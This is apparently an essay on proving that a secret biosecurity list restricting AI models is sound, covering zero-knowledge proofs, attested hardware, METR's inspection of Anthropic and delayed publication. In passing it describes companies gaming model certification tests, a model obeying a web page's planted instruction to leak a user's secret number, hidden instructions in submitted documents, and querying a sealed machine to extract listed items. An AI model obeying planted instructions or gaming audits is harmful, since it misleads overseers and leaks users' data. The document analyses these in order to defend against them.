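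These checks would not be enough for a specification, because a satisfiable S can still fail to restrict the model. Suppose S contains only the clause "no request concerns ricin". This is satisfiable, but it contradicts clause 3 above, so the authority could prove that S implies P even though S never requires the model to refuse anything. The best protection is to publish the wording of the rule and hide only the annex that lists the items, so that the authority cannot hide such a clause.

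Other specifications need a more expressive language. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to formulas that combine true-or-false variables with theories such as arithmetic, which a rule about doses would require. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) covers formulas containing "for all" and "there exists".

### Proofs written in Lean

For more complicated specifications, the authority could write its proof in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built zkPi, which proves in zero knowledge that a theorem has a valid Lean proof. Anyone can verify the zero-knowledge proof later, so it would suit a public log. SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, which announces a US National Security Agency prize for the work, reports that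 zkPi could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library within 4.5 minutes each, but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics.

zkPi also leaves out some features of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, avoided this by running an existing Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that it ran a given program correctly. It took 16 minutes to produce a proof that n + m = m + n, which an ordinary checker verifies in under three milliseconds. The finished proof was only four kilobytes long and took about 0.3 seconds to verify. An authority that approves a few specifications a year could wait far longer than 16 minutes.

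Mistakes in the checking program are a more serious problem than speed. According to Wang and colleagues, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had found a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curve cryptography, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to produce a valid proof that it had an even better algorithm, although it had no such algorithm. An authority should therefore publish its checking program and pay people to attack it before anyone relies on the proofs.

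### Provable facts about the 5,000 items

The biology list needs little of this machinery because most of the useful facts about it are simple. The authority could use a secret key k to compute a tag for each item, with the same kind of verifiable random function that CONIKS uses to hide names. It would then publish all the tags, with a zero-knowledge proof that they belong to the items in the logged commitment. Each item has only one possible tag, and outsiders can't work out which item a tag stands for.

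Two versions of the list might look like this, with a handful of tags standing in for thousands:

```
version 7    1c40   4f92   83ab   d207
version 8    1c40   4f92   83ab   a95e   d207
```

The authority could now prove several things:

- The list has 5,000 different items. Anyone can count the tags, and a repeated item would produce a repeated tag.
- The list meets the public minimum. The authority reveals the tag of each of the 70 toxins in P and proves that it is correct. If ricin's tag is 83ab, everyone can see that ricin is on the list.
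- Nothing on a public list of permitted items is blocked. The authority reveals the tags of the permitted items in the same way, and readers check that none of them appears.
- Version 8 only adds items. Every tag from version 7 is still there. If the authority had dropped 40 items at a company's request, 40 tags would have disappeared.
- At least three of five named experts signed each item. This takes a further zero-knowledge proof, because the signatures themselves would reveal the items.

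No formula defines which substances are dangerous enough to belong on the list, so the authority can't prove that the list is complete or that any particular item on it is dangerous. It could pad the 70 required toxins with 4,930 harmless compounds, and the first four checks would still succeed as long as none of those compounds was on the permitted list. The experts' signatures would make padding harder, but they wouldn't reveal what the authority had left out.

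Reversing the rule about signatures would be more useful. Each expert could log a commitment to the items she wants on the list, and the authority would have to prove that it had included every item proposed by at least three of the five. It could then no longer secretly leave out an item that most of its scientists had proposed.

Outsiders could also test whether the list is complete. After the authority has logged it, independent experts would name items that belong on it and ask for their tags. Suppose 5,000 items belong on the list and the authority has left out 300. If the experts could pick 50 of the 5,000 at random, the chance that all 50 were on the list would be about 0.94^50, or 4.5%, so they would probably discover the omission. But they couldn't pick at random, because nobody has a complete list. They would tend to name well-known dangers, which the authority is also least likely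 to have missed, so the list would look more complete than it was. They would have to ask in private, since a public answer could show attackers a gap.

Publishing tags also creates a risk that a plain commitment does not. As in CONIKS, anyone who stole k could test guesses, so a thief with a large database of compounds could identify every listed item in that database. An authority that found this too risky could publish only the commitment and prove the same facts with general zero-knowledge proofs, which would take more computing. It could also divide k among several servers.

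### Hidden lists of banned images

Researchers have already designed checks like these for another kind of secret list. Online services find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a fingerprint of each picture with a list of fingerprints. In 2021 Apple proposed a way to do this for photos stored in iCloud without showing users the list. Critics objected that a government could have political images added to the list and nobody outside would know. Apple later dropped the plan.

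*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols designed to address objections of this kind. The first lets outside groups certify that they approve the list. The second proves that a particular lawful image is not on it. The third ensures that users eventually find out if the system has wrongly matched one of their images. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot settle whether a list deserves trust.

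The first two protocols mainly protect against a list that contains too much. They would help researchers who worried that the biology model might refuse harmless requests. But the public has more to fear from a biology list that contains too little, and removing 300 items would make both checks easier to pass. The public minimum, the ban on removing items and the experts' own proposals are more useful against that risk.

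### Screening DNA orders against a protected database

DNA suppliers face a problem closer to the biology case. They need to compare orders with a database of hazardous sequences, but publishing the database could help attackers, and customers want their orders kept private. SecureDNA, a free screening system, keeps both the database and the orders secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues described it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024).

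The supplier's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number h. It needs to get h^k without learning k, and the servers that hold k must not learn h. The software therefore picks a random number b and sends the servers h^b. The servers raise this to the power k and return h^(bk). The software then raises h^(bk) to the power 1/b, calculated modulo q, to get h^k. It can then check whether h^k matches an entry in the database, which stores the hazardous sequences in the same disguised form.

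With the toy values p = 23, q = 11, h = 3, k = 7 and b = 2, the software sends 3^2 = 9. The servers compute 9^7, which is 4 modulo 23. 1/b is 6, because 2 × 6 is 1 modulo 11. Raising 4 to the power 6 gives 2 modulo 23, which is the same as 3^7, the value the software needed.

No single server needs to know k. If k is 7, one server can hold 3 and another 4. They return 9^3 and 9^4, which are 16 and 6 modulo 23. The product is 96, which is again 4 modulo 23. An authority could split its tag key this way, so that a thief would have to break into several servers to get it.

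Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million bases of DNA ordered from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It can screen orders as short as 30 bases. However, the cryptography doesn't show whether the database is complete, so suppliers and the public have to trust the people who choose its entries.

### Certificates for hidden models

Even a complete list is useless if the model doesn't follow it. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a hidden system meets a public specification in every possible run. Within two hours, the paper's more general method handled systems with about 4,000 possible states, and a second method, limited to systems with simple linear rules, handled about two million. This is enough for the network protocols and scheduling programs tested, but an AI model could receive far more than two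 million different ten-word requests. The proof would also have to show that the hidden formula faithfully describes the model. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* treats this as a separate problem, which ZKUNSAT does not solve.

Certificates for AI models therefore often rely on tests. The company commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge how well that model does on a set of test questions. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can pass such a test with a bad model. If it knows the questions before it has to commit, it can choose training data that makes the model do well on those questions and badly on everything else. In one attack, a model was more than 99% accurate on the test data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, and standard statistical tests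 didn't detect the manipulated training data.

Luck and colleagues also found that a company could weaken a certificate of privacy by duplicating people's records in the training data, without knowing any test questions. They examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable to these kinds of attacks. Several of the six were vulnerable because their designers had suggested using public test data.

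In a test of accuracy or fairness, the company should commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh questions at random. The company then proves how the committed model answers them. With 40,000 questions, a model whose true error rate is more than two percentage points above the permitted rate has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The auditor needs new questions for each test, because the company has seen the old ones.

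Two percentage points is too much for the biology model. If the questions cover the 5,000 items evenly and the permitted error rate is zero, a model that helps with 100 of them could still pass. The questions would also reveal what is on the list, so only someone allowed to read the list could write them.

A company could also certify one model and secretly serve another. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* that an auditor pose as an ordinary user, then demand proof that certain answers came from the model the company committed to. Because the company has to prove only a small sample of its answers, its service slows by about 1%. In one example, the company cheats on a tenth of requests, and an audit of a false answer has only a 1% chance of detecting it. About 3,000 audits would still expose the company with 95% probability.

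Random audits work against a company that swaps models to save money, because it has to cheat often to save much. But someone planning a biological attack might need only a few answers. If the company sent one request in a million to an unrestricted model, 3,000 audits would have only a 0.3% chance of including such a request, even if every audit could detect the wrong model. Attested hardware, which can report what software it is running, may better ensure that the approved model answers every request. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked proofs all the way from a model's training data to its answers.

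### Why the choice of P matters most

These proofs are best suited to one of the five questions about an authority, whether an approval obeys the published rules. For example, an outsider who sees only two sealed entries can learn that the newer list still contains everything in the older one. The proofs don't show that the authority logged every approval, and they don't give anyone the power to revoke a bad one. Detecting an altered record depends on the commitment, with or without a proof.

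Whether the specification is safe also depends on what the proof leaves out. Verifying that S implies P tells outsiders that every model obeying S also obeys P. They would know as much if the authority had published P as the entire specification. If P requires only that the list contain at least one item, the authority can produce a valid proof even when the list is worthless.

The authority can't solve this by making P as strict as S, because P is public. P can include ricin, but not the obscure precursor that is the reason the list is secret. The proof is therefore most informative about the items that least need to be hidden. P could instead refer to categories, for example by requiring at least 200 items from each of ten broad classes, with experts certifying which class each item belongs to. But narrow classes would leave attackers fewer compounds to guess among. Berrang and colleagues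 similarly warn that a public specification may be precise enough to reveal the hidden system.

The authority shouldn't choose P alone, since it would be tempted to pick a rule that its list already satisfies. A legislature or an independent scientific body could set P after a public debate, before the authority commits to S. Even then, an authority that knows P in advance can write a list that satisfies it but contains nothing else of value, much as a company can train a model for a test it has already seen. Private questions from independent experts, chosen after the list is in the log, would make this harder.

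## Inspectors, sealed machines and later publication

Independent experts can test the biology list with private questions, but they will miss any danger they don't think to ask about. Judging the whole list requires reading it. The authority could admit human inspectors, or have a machine process the list and release only the finding. It could also publish the list later, if doing so ever becomes harmless.

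### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

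Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table resembles a Vaughn index, except that the inspector wrote it instead of the organisation withholding the information.

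Such statements are useful because they differ from one report to the next. Earlier in the year, METR had examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A reader of both reports therefore knows to be more cautious about the evidence in the later one.

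METR's access also revealed a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

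Others now want to see what METR saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11.

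If METR had logged a commitment to each paragraph of the full report when the report was finished, a committee that received a confidential copy could check that nobody had edited the copy. METR also had to work from the data Anthropic gave it. A company could prepare flattering figures for such a visit, but that would be harder if it had logged a commitment to each month's figures as soon as it compiled them.

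### California's rules on redaction

California has had a law on redacting AI safety documents since January 2026. SB 53 makes developers of the largest AI models publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect:

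- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States.

A developer may also redact information to comply with federal or state law. In the published version it must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules limit what a company can redact, but the company decides which redactions are necessary, and the law doesn't require any outsider to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation, which an inspector who saw both versions could provide. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage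 Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge the redactions as well as the argument.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether the unredacted text it produces in the fourth year is the original, which also weakens the duty to keep that text. Requiring a cryptographic commitment to the original next to each redacted document would solve this with almost no extra work.

### Who chooses the inspectors, and what they may say

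Anthropic itself chose METR as an evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. METR now has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

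METR's November findings are some evidence against capture, since they contradicted the company's public account. But Gyges's last objection still stands. An inspector who expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften it, and outsiders would see only the softened version. METR warned in 2025 that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

Neither the authority nor the company should choose the inspectors of the biology list. A legislature could appoint 20 scientists for fixed terms, pay them from a levy on all licensed developers, and have a court draw three names by lot for each inspection. It may be hard to find 20 people who know enough biology and have no ties to the industry. Scientists from public health agencies and universities abroad would widen the pool, if the list's classification allowed it.

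Inspectors of a hazardous list have to accept some limits on what they publish. The danger is that the authority uses those limits to delete a bad verdict. To prevent this, the rules could list a few findings that inspectors may always publish without asking anyone:

- whether the document they read matched the logged commitment
- whether the authority refused to show them anything
- how many of them thought that the list left out something serious.

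None of these would reveal an item. Inspectors also need legal protection if they go further and report a danger to the police or a legislature. SB 53 protects employees who assess serious risks and report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't cover outside evaluators.

Even independent inspectors who can speak freely may be wrong. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would resist control. She would therefore rather see the evidence published than have people rely on opaque judgement. The authority can't publish the evidence behind each item on its list, but it can publish its criteria for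 adding items, so that all inspectors at least answer the same question.

Each inspector also adds a place from which the list could leak. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March somebody stole a key for using public AI models, and in May somebody probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. Inspectors should therefore read the biology list on the authority's premises and take no copy away. They should compute the hash on their own offline device, because a computer supplied by the authority could display a match whatever the document contained.

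### Drawing a sample after the entries are fixed

Reading a list of 5,000 items properly might take experts weeks, so inspectors may have time for only some of the approvals. A log lets them choose fairly. Suppose it holds 200 sealed approvals, 4 of them bad, and the inspectors read 40 chosen at random. They miss all the bad ones only if all 4 are among the 160 they don't read. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

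```
1 - (160 × 159 × 158 × 157) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 59%
```

In general, for N approvals of which b are bad, and a sample of n, the chance is

```
1 - choose(N - b, n) / choose(N, n)
```

where choose(N, n) is the number of different ways to pick n things out of N.

The inspectors would need to read 105 approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one approval is bad, reading 40 finds it 20% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose an authority that is often careless, but a poor way to catch a single favour. The inspectors should read every approval that departs from the standard list, since a favour is most likely to be among them, and sample the rest. An authority that grants only three approvals a year should open them all.

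The authority has to log its commitments before anyone draws the sample, because otherwise it could improve the 40 documents it knew the inspectors would read. If it refuses to open one of the chosen entries, the inspectors should count that entry as bad.

Nobody should be able to influence the draw either. If the sample were calculated from the log's own public root hash, the authority could change the random value in its latest entry, which changes the root, and look at the resulting sample before publishing. Each attempt has a 41% chance of missing all four bad approvals, so two or three attempts would usually be enough. The inspectors could instead publish a rule in advance for turning the next national lottery result into 40 entry numbers.

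### Hardware that can report what it is running

A machine could read every approval, and it might reveal less than a person. Outsiders would need to know which program it ran and that the program read the logged document. Attested hardware is designed to provide this evidence. The processor keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read, and reports on the program as follows:

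1. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and settings, called a measurement.
2. An outsider sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer her with an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key certified by its manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature, and compares the measurement with that of a program whose code she or someone she trusts has read.

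In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) applies this to a science agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret because applicants would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may want to know whether the agency used the same rules for everyone. The agency therefore logs hashes of the approved model, rules and prompt when it adopts them. For each proposal, the hardware signs a bundle that contains the hash of the submitted file, the measurement, the time and the model's evaluation. An appeals body can then verify that the approved model applied the approved rules to the file the applicant sent, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

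Bicakci stresses that none of this makes an evaluation fair or correct. If the rules are bad, the hardware proves only that the agency applied them consistently. He also sees a conflict of interest in an agency maintaining its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to do it. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of speed or cost.

For the biology list, the criteria could be public while the list itself stayed secret. The program would check the list against the logged commitment, then use a language model to assess whether it met the criteria. The hardware would sign the model's finding together with the commitment, to show which log entry the finding concerned.

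The document may contain instructions meant to influence the model's finding. Bicakci worries about applicants who hide instructions, such as an order to award full marks, in white text or a file's metadata. His software removes these before the model sees the document and records what it removed. An authority could likewise hide an instruction to approve the list among its 5,000 items. The program can prevent most of this by accepting only chemical and genetic identifiers in a fixed format, with no room for sentences.

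### Limits on what leaves the machine

A free-form report by the model could reveal items on the list, either by accident or because somebody had manipulated it. The program should therefore release only a bounded finding, which is one of a few answers fixed in advance, such as "adequate", "inadequate" or "unable to decide".

If outsiders could put their own yes-or-no questions to the machine, they could use the answers to identify items on the list. An attacker with a database of 10 million compounds could ask whether the list contained anything from the first half of the database, then keep halving the part that held a listed item. He would identify one after 24 questions, since 2^24 is about 17 million. The authority and the inspectors should agree on a few questions for each version of the list, and the machine should answer only those.

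*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to track what a sealed machine releases. In its system, CORDE, a language model handles a user's private data inside attested hardware. Before any of that data leaves, the software must record its exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that runs on separate attested hardware. It sends the data only after the log confirms the record. The user can later retrieve all the records about her data, and gets an error if any are missing or altered.

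In a demonstration, a user gave the model a secret reference number and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address. The model sent the number and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the number.

CORDE adds little delay. On 723 test tasks in which the model used simulated services such as shopping and music apps, the average time rose 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. The log could confirm about 880 records a second. Shiina and colleagues compared the 13,402 requests that had reached the simulated services with the log, and each one matched a record.

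The demonstration also shows why the biology list needs stricter treatment. A user who discovers that a reference number has leaked can ask for a new one, but the authority can't take back a leaked toxin. The authority's machine should release only the permitted findings, and log those too. The log would then show how often people consulted the machine and whether anyone ran it repeatedly until it gave the answer they wanted.

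### Trust in chip makers

Both designs depend on the processors' manufacturers. If a manufacturer leaked its signing keys, or a government forced it to hand them over, somebody could forge reports from hardware that didn't exist. Bicakci thinks that states with detailed knowledge of a processor might manage forgeries that ordinary attackers could not. Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware works as its makers promise, and don't cover attacks that infer secrets from timing. They also accept that a provider could hide data inside an innocent-looking record, and rely on its fear of discovery to deter this.

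Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, which would allow them to forge reports. The manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks.

This makes it hard to decide where to put the machine. If the authority kept it in its own building, it could forge a favourable finding. If the inspectors kept it, one of them might extract the list. Bicakci suggests using processors from several manufacturers for high-stakes decisions. The authority and the inspectors could each hold a machine with a different make of processor, and the public would accept a finding only if both machines signed it. To forge a finding, the authority would then have to break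 into the inspectors' machine as well. But both machines would hold the whole list, so someone could steal it from either one.

### How far to rely on a model's judgement

Inspectors can measure how well the model detects gaps before they rely on it. They could take lists that experts consider complete, remove some items from half of them, and count how many of the gaps the model detects.

Suppose the model flags 80% of bad approvals and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 200 approvals with 4 bad ones, it would flag about 13, of which about 3 would be bad. Human inspectors could read all 13. If the model's mistakes were independent, the flagged approvals would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one bad one, compared with 59% for a random sample of 40.

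The mistakes would probably not be independent. An authority with a copy of the model could privately test a weak list on it and adjust the list until it passed. Inspectors should therefore choose the model after the authority has logged its commitments, and should still read a random sample of the approvals the model doesn't flag. Used this way, a machine seems most useful for sorting approvals so that people read the flagged ones first.

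### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

If the authority could safely publish a specification after some years, anyone could then judge it without trusting an inspector or a processor. Anthropic has tried this with unpatched software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents that covered, among other things, attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and weaknesses in cryptography libraries.

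Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind the hashes "could be empty", but they offer other evidence that the flaws were real. Security contractors read 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The contractors were in effect human inspectors, although Anthropic had hired them.

Anthropic described its promise to open the hashes in two slightly different ways. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it would reveal the details after a fix was in place, whereas Carlini and colleagues promised them within 135 days of reporting the flaw. If nobody repaired the flaw, the details could stay secret indefinitely under the first wording, while under the second Anthropic would have to publish them even though they were still dangerous. A deadline puts pressure on the people who have to make the repair, which is the usual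 argument for having one.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the text behind any of the April hashes. In May the post still gave only a hash for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines. For flaws that the company had reported by the day of the post, the 135 days ended on August 20. Anthropic's larger public ledger lists public advisories for some of the flaws. An advisory describes a flaw, but people also need the exact text that was hashed to check the hash.

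The ledger's entries are revealed in stages. At first, readers see only a hash and a date. After Anthropic has sent its report to the software's maintainers, readers also see the date of discovery and how serious the flaw is. The project's name is revealed later. An approval log could also work this way, for instance by revealing after one year which company an approval was for, and after five years how the reviewers voted.

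### Setting a date for the opening

A method of making a toxin can't be made safe with a patch, as a software flaw can, and it could even become more dangerous if laboratory equipment gets cheaper. Arrangements for releasing a document later differ mainly in who can stop the release if the document still needs to be secret.

The authority can set a fixed expiry date by promising in the log to open the entry on a certain day. Everyone can see if it misses the date, which guards against officials forgetting a sealed entry. But the entry stays sealed unless the authority opens it, and the authority can refuse.

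Under automatic declassification, a document becomes public unless somebody intervenes. The United States declassifies historically valuable records this way after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. The biology list would probably qualify for the exemption covering information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Automatic release can expose hazardous information. In 1998 Congress worried that agencies were releasing nuclear weapons data by mistake, so it ordered them to check records page by page unless the records were highly unlikely to contain such data.

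Split custody takes the decision away from the authority. The document is encrypted and deposited in an archive, and the key is divided among five custodians, any three of whom can together open it. They might be a judge, a scientific academy, an opposition politician, an archivist and a foreign regulator. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or losing their share, there is less than a 1% chance that at least three will fail and nobody will be able to open the document. The chance that three of them conspire to open it early is equally small if each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. Custodians appointed by the same minister would not be independent, so different institutions should choose them.

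Time-lock encryption removes the decision altogether. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed locking a document with a calculation that takes a known number of steps. The solver starts with 2 and keeps squaring, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. With n = 253 and ten squarings, the sequence is

```
2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71
```

The last number, 71, is the key to the document. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 253 is 11 × 23 and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2^10 by 10 × 22 leaves a remainder of 144, and 2^144 also gives 71. A real puzzle would replace 253 with a number far too large for anyone else to factor and use perhaps trillions of squarings, but the shortcut would still take only a moment.

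The difficulty is predicting how fast computers will become. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer, and another team needed only two months with special hardware. A newer method uses a network of organisations that jointly publish a new signature every few seconds. Anyone can encrypt a document so that a particular future signature will unlock it. The timing is precise, but enough members must stay honest, and the network must still exist when the signature is due.

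Time-locks suit a document that will certainly be harmless by a known date, such as the questions for next month's test of a model. They would be reckless for the biology list because, once the authority had published the encrypted file, nobody could postpone its opening, even if the list were still dangerous. Split custody is safer because the custodians can decide to wait.

There may never be a right date to publish the whole list, but the authority could reveal items one at a time if it had committed to each separately. Some items will become public anyway, when a government adds them to an official list of dangerous substances or scientists publish a warning. If 40 new dangers became public this way over ten years, the authority would have to show whether each was on version 7 of the list. If 10 were missing, outsiders would have evidence, ten years late, that the list had serious gaps.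 Dangers that become public may not be typical of those that stay hidden, so this result would be only a rough guide to the list's other gaps. But the authority could not choose which dangers came to light, and its reviewers would know from the start that their list would be tested this way.
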